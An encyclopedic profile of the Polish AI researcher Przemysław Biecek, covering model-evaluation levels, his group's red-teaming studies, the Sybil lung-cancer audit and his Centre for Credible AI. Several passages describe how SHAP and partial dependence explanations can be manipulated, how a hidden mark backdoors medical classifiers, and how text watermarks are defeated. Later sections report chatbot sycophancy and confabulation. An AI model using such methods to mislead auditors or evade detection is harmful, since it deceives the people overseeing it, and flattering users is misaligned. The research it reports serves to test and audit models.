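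To show that verification needs more attention, they collected failures of well-known models. GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and LLaMA-2 invented court cases in 69–88% of tested legal queries. GPT-4 gave a different diagnosis or treatment in 37% of paired clinical cases that differed only in the patient's gender or race. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates don't describe current ones. Biecek and Samek expected this and wrote that newer versions would fix some errors and introduce others. The examples still support their broader point that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in a particular field.

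Their most practical proposal is a scale of model evaluation levels based on the data used for testing. Suppose an insurer trains a model on car policies sold in Warsaw from 2022 to 2024 and uses it to set prices.

- Level 0: The insurer doesn't test the model at all, or it reuses the model for another task, such as pricing motorcycle policies, without a new test.
- Level 1: It tests the model on the policies used for training. A model that had simply memorised those drivers would pass.
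- Level 2: It holds back a random fifth of the policies and tests on those. This catches memorisation, but the test drivers still come from the same city and the same years.
- Level 3: It tests on policies from 2025, or from Kraków, so a rise in repair costs or a difference in traffic can now show up as an error. Audit teams in financial institutions already do this for large credit-scoring models.
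- Level 4: Testers behave like customers who want a cheaper policy. They change the declared mileage, the number of drivers or the days spent abroad, and watch the price, without seeing inside the model.
- Level 5: The testers have the model itself, as a thief would. They can follow its decision paths and calculate which false statement would lower the price most.

The scale is useful because it makes a vague claim like "we tested the model" specific. But it sets no minimum standard, so an hour of half-hearted attempts to fool the model and a month of hard work would both count as level 4. The levels also don't replace one another. A model that resists dishonest customers can still go wrong when repair costs rise, so the insurer needs level 3 even if it has done level 4.

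### A soil model with too few ideas

Biecek's group brings much of its model testing together under the name MI²RedTeam. In 2019, for instance, members tested how spelling mistakes and keyboard errors affected language-processing models. In 2024 they tested Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, for weaknesses including its use in recognising celebrities' faces.

A study from the same year comes close to the RED ideal. In *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) examined the model that won a competition to estimate phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity in soil from aerial images. The images record 150 narrow bands of light, from which the model computes 1,200 input features. The winning model inspired another intended for the Intuition-1 satellite.

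About 90% of the model's predictions fell within a narrow range, so it did badly on unusual soils. SHAP values suggested that it relied on less than 1% of its features. To check, the team trained a new version on three of the 1,200 features. The average error rose from 22.6 to 23.3 for phosphorus and from 48.4 to 48.7 for potassium. Across all the versions they tried, no error rose by more than about 5%.

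The retraining makes this explanation credible, because a model with only the few features SHAP identified as important did almost as well. But the test didn't show that relying on so few features caused the narrow range, though the team suspected it did. MI²RedTeam says in its summary that they "enhanced" the model. They made it smaller, which matters on a satellite with little computing power, but didn't improve its accuracy.

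### Explanations that mislead

People can also distort an explanation on purpose. In 2022, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek showed that a person can manipulate a partial dependence plot by altering the data used to draw it. The formula f = 10·x₁·x₂ from the example above shows why. When x₂ is 1 in half of the cases, the plot for x₁ rises from 0 to 5. If someone gives the auditor a dataset where x₂ is 1 in only a tenth of cases, the plot rises from 0 to 1, and x₁ seems to have little effect, even though the model hasn't changed. Their algorithms searched for such alterations automatically, and in another 2022 paper Baniecki and Biecek manipulated SHAP explanations in much the same way. An auditor therefore has to know where the data behind a chart came from.

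Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by using models with built-in explanations. A prototype-based classifier compares parts of a new picture with stored examples and displays the closest matches, so its decisions appear to rest on the reasoning "this looks like that". In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored examples in three versions of such a classifier for bird species with pieces of car photos. One explanation then matched a bird's eye with a car's headlight. The best version still named the right species 85.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% when it used bird examples. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

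In a second experiment, on skin lesions and bone X-rays, they trained a similar type of classifier so that a small added mark changed its prediction. The mark worked about 85% of the time, and in many of the examples they show, the explanation gives no sign of it.

The attacks showed that the similarity a model calculates can differ from the similarity a person sees. When the stored examples are birds, a viewer finds a plausible resemblance and assumes that the model used it. The results don't show that ordinary prototype classifiers are misleading, because these were deliberate attacks by people with full access to the models. Baniecki and Biecek suggested that models built around named concepts might be safer, but nobody had yet tested them against hidden marks of this kind.

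### Sybil and the edge of the lung

The group's most thorough test so far is of Sybil, a model that estimates a person's six-year risk of lung cancer from one CT scan. Sybil had done well in many clinical evaluations, but those compared its predictions with patients' outcomes. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) used a method they called S(H)NAP to alter the scans and see which changes affected the prediction.

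One half of the method removes nodules, the small spots in the lung that may be cancer, and uses a generative model to fill each gap with realistic healthy tissue. With two nodules, this gives four scans, showing both, only the first, only the second, and neither. Comparing Sybil's scores on these scans gives the separate effect of each nodule and the interaction between them, which is calculated the same way iBreakDown does for pairs of inputs. For most patients, adding up the nodules' separate effects reproduced Sybil's scores almost perfectly, and including the interactions between pairs accounted for nearly all the rest. The other half inserts a nodule of known type at many places in a scan and records how the score changes each time.

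All of this depends on the altered scans looking real, because Sybil might otherwise be reacting to traces of the editing. Two radiologists therefore judged whether 40 small blocks of lung tissue, half of them generated, were real. They were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few blocks, though, the test could have missed a modest ability to spot the fakes.

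Sybil's predictions were often sensible. For example, nodules raised the risk score more when they were in the upper lobes, where doctors also consider them more suspicious. But in many confirmed cancers, the nodules contributed almost nothing to the score. For one patient with cancer, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, but nearly all of it came from the background of the scan. In a patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. The team presents these as individual cases and does not report how often electrodes distort the predictions.

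The team has broader evidence for another weakness. It made about 200,000 insertions, using 20 nodules and 12 scans, and found that Sybil was less sensitive to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung, where adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, mostly starts. Distance from the edge alone explained only 7% of the variation in the scores, but 46% once the analysis allowed the effect to differ between nodules, so the loss of sensitivity is much greater for some nodules than for others.

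An explanation from S(H)NAP deserves more trust than a heatmap because the team changed one thing in the scan and measured the effect. The explanation is still only as good as the generated tissue, and the generator worked less well on unusually large nodules. The method is model-agnostic, so an outside auditor could use it to test a commercial product.

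## What does he do now, and what does he say in public about AI?

Alongside his two professorships, Biecek runs the Warsaw University of Technology's Centre for Credible AI (CCAI). The centre has taken over much of the work he and Samek had called for, which is to find faults in models. Biecek's homepage says he also leads MI2.AI. Several people from that group, including Hubert Baniecki, now work at the centre too.

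### The Centre for Credible AI

The centre's money comes from the European Union, and the Foundation for Polish Science distributes it through its International Research Agendas programme. In the third call, the foundation chose three projects to share nearly PLN 90 million, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *PLN 30 million for the Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at WUT*. The Centre for Credible AI's project page lists an award of PLN 29,971,105 for 2025–2029, which is the whole budget and just under the programme's limit of PLN 30 million. The foundation also wanted a plan for commercialising the results, and Biecek said the challenge was to reconcile that plan with the scientific aims.

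According to Warsaw University of Technology, the centre began work on 1 June 2025. It officially opened on 7 October. Its strategic partner is Samek's institute, Fraunhofer HHI, and Samek spoke at the opening. In the Foundation for Polish Science's *Centre for Credible AI* (2025), Biecek said he wanted the centre to become the European benchmark for explainable and credible AI within five years.

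The centre plans to develop explanation methods for time series and medical images, and to test whether models that predict protein structure obey the laws of biophysics. It promises audit tools that it can sell to companies, and standards for them that fit the EU's AI Act. It also promises the public an independent observatory to monitor the safety and transparency of widely used AI systems, including large language models (LLMs), the kind used in chatbots.

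There is probably demand for the standards. Pamela Krzypkowska, who sat on the panel at the opening as a director in the digital ministry, now chairs Poland's commission on the development and safety of AI. She said most Polish companies do not understand the rules on AI and that this is in a sense not their fault, as Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026) reports.

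The observatory is harder to combine with the centre's other work. The centre expects to support itself in the long run partly through work with industry, so it may one day have to publish criticism of a company it hopes to have as a client. Biecek has called for independent research hubs, and in 2024 he and the physicist Julian Sienkiewicz, who now works at the centre, helped write a study of Big Tech's influence over AI research.

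### Four teams, and the search for leaders

The grant announcement named a leader for each of four teams. In May 2026, the Centre for Credible AI's *Our team* page listed only Biecek of those four leaders, with the other three posts "to be announced". The team names had also changed, and two now come from the division of explanations into RED, for developers, and BLUE, for users.

| Team in May 2026 | Subject | Leader in the grant announcement | Later developments |
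|---|---|---|---|
| RED-XAI | Testing, exploring and controlling models that combine text, images and other data | Przemysław Biecek | Biecek leads it |
| BLUE-XAI | Users' trust, ethical requirements and the social effects of AI | Katarzyna Budzyńska | The university advertised the post in October 2025, under the name XAI4Human |
| BIO-XAI | Genomics and molecular modelling | Dariusz Plewczyński | The university selected Damian Wójtowicz |
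| PHYS-XAI | Whether a model's predictions respect physical laws | Janusz Hołyst | The university advertised what appears to be this post in January 2026, under the name ComplexSystems4AI |

It is unclear why the three original leaders did not take up the posts. Wójtowicz came first among five candidates in a competition that opened on 31 October 2025, according to Warsaw University of Technology's notice of the result, *Rozstrzygnięcie konkursu na stanowisko adiunkta*, but he was not on the team page in May 2026. He may not have started yet, but the university warned in its other calls for leaders that winning did not guarantee a job.

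For the physics post, Warsaw University of Technology's *Informacja o konkursie* (2026) offered PLN 255,000–320,000 a year before tax and set 31 May 2026 as the deadline for a decision. The committee was to compare up to three of each candidate's achievements with work at the world's best centres, and to consider experience in leading a team and commercialising research. The outcomes of this competition and the one for XAI4Human are unclear.

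Senior researchers were evidently hard to attract. In October 2025 the university also advertised an associate professorship in each of the three teams. One person applied for each, and the committee chose nobody, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *Rozstrzygnięcie konkursu na stanowisko Profesora uczelni* and two matching notices for XAI4Human and BioXAI. But seven people applied for an assistant professorship in March 2026, and the committee chose two: Agata Wijata, who had already worked with the European Space Agency, and Maciej Szymkowski.

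By May 2026 the centre had reached its planned size of about 20, listing 19 researchers besides Biecek. But the vacant team-leader posts covered three of its four subjects, leaving those teams with nobody to set their direction. Competition for staff has also grown. In January 2026 the University of Warsaw started its own centre for trustworthy AI in the life sciences, with another PLN 30 million from the same foundation (University of Warsaw, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence for life sciences centre*).

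By May 2026 the Centre for Credible AI was further along with its research than with its other work. It reported on its news page that Baniecki and Bartłomiej Sobieski had presented work at NeurIPS 2025, that a joint paper with a laboratory at the University of Technology Sydney would appear at ICLR 2026 (the two are among the main machine-learning conferences), and that its researchers had audited the lung cancer model Sybil. However, MI2.AI was already publishing papers of this kind before the centre existed. The centre had reported nothing yet there about the observatory, an audit standard or a commercial tool, but these aren't late, since the grant runs to 2029.

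### Responsibility and criticism

Biecek had been saying for years that people put too much faith in models. In an interview with Maciej Chojnowski, undated but probably from around 2020, he explained that anyone who builds a model accepts a compromise between the number of decisions it automates and the number of mistakes it makes. Many mistakes are tolerable in online advertising if they are not systematic, but mistakes in health or employment are much more serious. Problems start when users assume that the system never fails. He attributed this assumption partly to laziness, since many people would like someone else to decide for them, and partly to companies whose promises were growing faster than AI itself.

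He was firm that responsibility for AI stays with the people who build or use it. AI is a tool, he said, and nobody calls a hammer ethical or unethical.

Chojnowski asked him about a worry raised by Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, that a black box made to explain its decisions would produce a soothing story unrelated to how it had reached them. Biecek partly agreed. He said developers could easily build a system that inspires confidence without working well if that was the goal they set for it. He wanted explanations that support "critical thinking and nitpicking". For example, a doctor could see arguments for different treatments from several models, and in hard cases would have to choose between them. He accepted that this takes effort, so the system could require less attention in typical cases. Deciding which cases are typical is then a weak point, because a model can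 give a wrong answer with high confidence when a patient is unusual.

### Detecting what a model has written

In 2023 Biecek published *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* with Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and seven others. They proposed a legal rule requiring an organisation to show that it can reliably recognise a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. The organisation would also have to give the public a tool for checking whether a text or picture came from the model.

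One way to do this is a watermark. Suppose the software secretly puts half of all words on a list, changes the list as the text goes on, and makes the model choose listed words slightly more often, which a reader would not notice. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 listed words, give or take 7, so a text with 140 is very unlikely to have occurred by chance. Alternatively, the company can store everything its model produces and search it for a match.

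The main objection is that people who want to deceive can get round both methods. If another program rewrites the text, the share of listed words drifts back towards half. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can switch the watermark off, and the company never sees the output. A negative result also means little, because the text may come from a different model. The rule would still catch people who don't hide what they did, probably including a good deal of everyday misuse, but it would do much less against an organised disinformation campaign.

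Lawmakers have taken up parts of the idea. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act, from the same year, is closer to the proposal because it requires large providers to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. Neither law requires a proven detector before a model is released. Some companies have applied such measures to their own products, as Google has with its SynthID watermark.

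### Persuasive models

By late 2025 Biecek was worried about how convincing AI models had become. "Models learn to hack our thinking system to convince us of something," he told the Polish Press Agency. Science in Poland published the interview in English as *AI ‘hacks our thinking system' to appear correct, warns expert*, and Polskie Radio covered it on 31 December in *Polish AI expert warns chatbots are built to persuade* (2025).

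His explanation starts with the difficulty of measuring mistakes. Developers can count a model's mistakes when it looks for tumours on X-rays, but for a growing number of tasks they have no good measure. He argued that many language models are optimised to satisfy users instead of giving correct solutions, so an answer that sounds right can do well even if it is wrong. Discrimination is similarly hard to test for, because although the law forbids it, nobody can guarantee that a system is fair without first translating the prohibition into something a tester can measure.

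He said that even specialists lose their vigilance when a credible-looking system makes a suggestion, and then make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. Neither report includes figures for this, but it fits the study of overconfident data scientists that he and Samek had cited. He said researchers used to ask how to increase trust in AI and now increasingly ask how to reduce excessive trust. He also warned about flattery, which in rare cases can contribute to psychosis, and about chatbots that cannot tell whether they are helping a child with homework or a scientist with results.

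Biecek also said in the interview that models can give the definition and formula from a physics textbook but "cannot deduce the implications of such an equation". That claim is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof is a chain of implications, so models can deduce what follows from a set of definitions.

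His wider point was about the physical world, and the mathematics doesn't settle it. According to Polskie Radio, he was contrasting people, who can estimate how far a ball will fly in conditions they have never seen, with models that fall back on average answers outside their training data. Many predictive models have this weakness, and the planned physics team would study it. He gave weaker evidence about chatbots, recalling a conference at which people asked a model how many strawberries there are in the letter "r", and it answered three. One mistake by an unnamed model shows little about what such systems can do in general.

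### The worst AI blunders of 2025

At the end of that year he ran a public poll, Epic Fails, to choose the most spectacular AI failure. In *Czterej jeźdźcy AI-pokalipsy* ("The Four Horsemen of the AI-pocalypse"), an essay for the popular mathematics magazine *Delta*, Biecek (2026) sorted the entries under four risks.

The first is confabulation, which he prefers to the usual word "hallucination". A hallucination is a false perception, but a language model perceives nothing and fills gaps with something that fits. The two cases with the most votes were both confabulations. A Polish company, Exdrog, had to justify its low bid of 15.5 million złoty for road maintenance and submitted 280 pages from an AI system. A competitor found that some of the tax rulings cited in them did not exist, and the appeals body excluded Exdrog from the tender. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded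 part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars after a lawyer found invented references in a report for the government.

The second is disinformation. Biecek argued that a campaign once needed a troll farm with dozens of writers, but one operator can now produce articles for a fraction of a grosz each. He gave a milder example, in which a Polish member of parliament asked ChatGPT for a short, strong post against the prime minister's speech, then mistakenly published the whole conversation, including her instruction to focus more on lies and manipulation.

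The third is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. He traced it to a training method in which people rate a model's answers. People tend to like agreement, so the model learns to agree. In one test, the YouTuber Eddy Burback told ChatGPT that he had been the world's cleverest baby in 1996, and it congratulated him.

Biecek thought the fourth risk, impunity, was different because it determines who bears the consequences of the other three. A man who wanted to cut down on table salt asked ChatGPT for a substitute, took sodium bromide for three months and poisoned himself. A carmaker is responsible for its brakes, Biecek wrote, but a chatbot's terms of use pass the whole risk to the user. In the earlier interview he had held both makers and users responsible. Now he complained that the makers had escaped their share of the responsibility, though he didn't propose a law to change this.

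A poll of blunders can't show how often models fail, because people nominate only wrong answers. Biecek also wrote that models can search millions of documents, generate hypotheses, write code and be a partner in thinking, provided people learn to check them.

The essay is also the closest he has come to discussing extreme risk. He offered the poll to counter the story that artificial general intelligence, with its own will and consciousness, is on its way. He contrasted his "real" risks with those that investors describe to naive people to push up share prices. He dismisses such risks more than he argues against them. Bengio and Russell, who signed the 2023 proposal with him, are academics who have warned publicly about extreme risks, and a system would not need to be conscious to be dangerous. Searches found no statement by Biecek on slowing AI development or on the mathematical proofs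 of 2026.

### Comics, courses and awards

Biecek was explaining data to the public before he began warning about AI. He founded the SmarterPoland foundation, which supports education in data analysis, and more than 10,000 people have taken his online course *Pogromcy Danych* (roughly "Data Busters"), according to Nauka w Polsce. While he was with the OECD's PISA team, he had the idea of using comics, which became *Beta i Bit*, a series of more than ten books that use mathematics and computing to help readers understand data and AI models. He has also given Model Science a shorter Polish name, *modelologia*, which is the title of his chapter in Kaczorowski, Słowiński and Biecek (2025), a volume from the Polish Academy of Sciences.

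He helped build the Polish community of R users through regular meetings, and brought useR! 2026, the international conference for R users, to Warsaw. His awards include a Fulbright STEM Impact Award (the year and host institution are unclear) and the "Frontiers in AI" distinction from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań.

On 16 November 2026 the Foundation for Polish Science, which also funds his centre, gave him its Maciej W. Grabski distinction for improving public understanding of science. The virologist Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska received it too. The foundation cited his work on the proper analysis and presentation of data and his consistent debunking of myths about AI.
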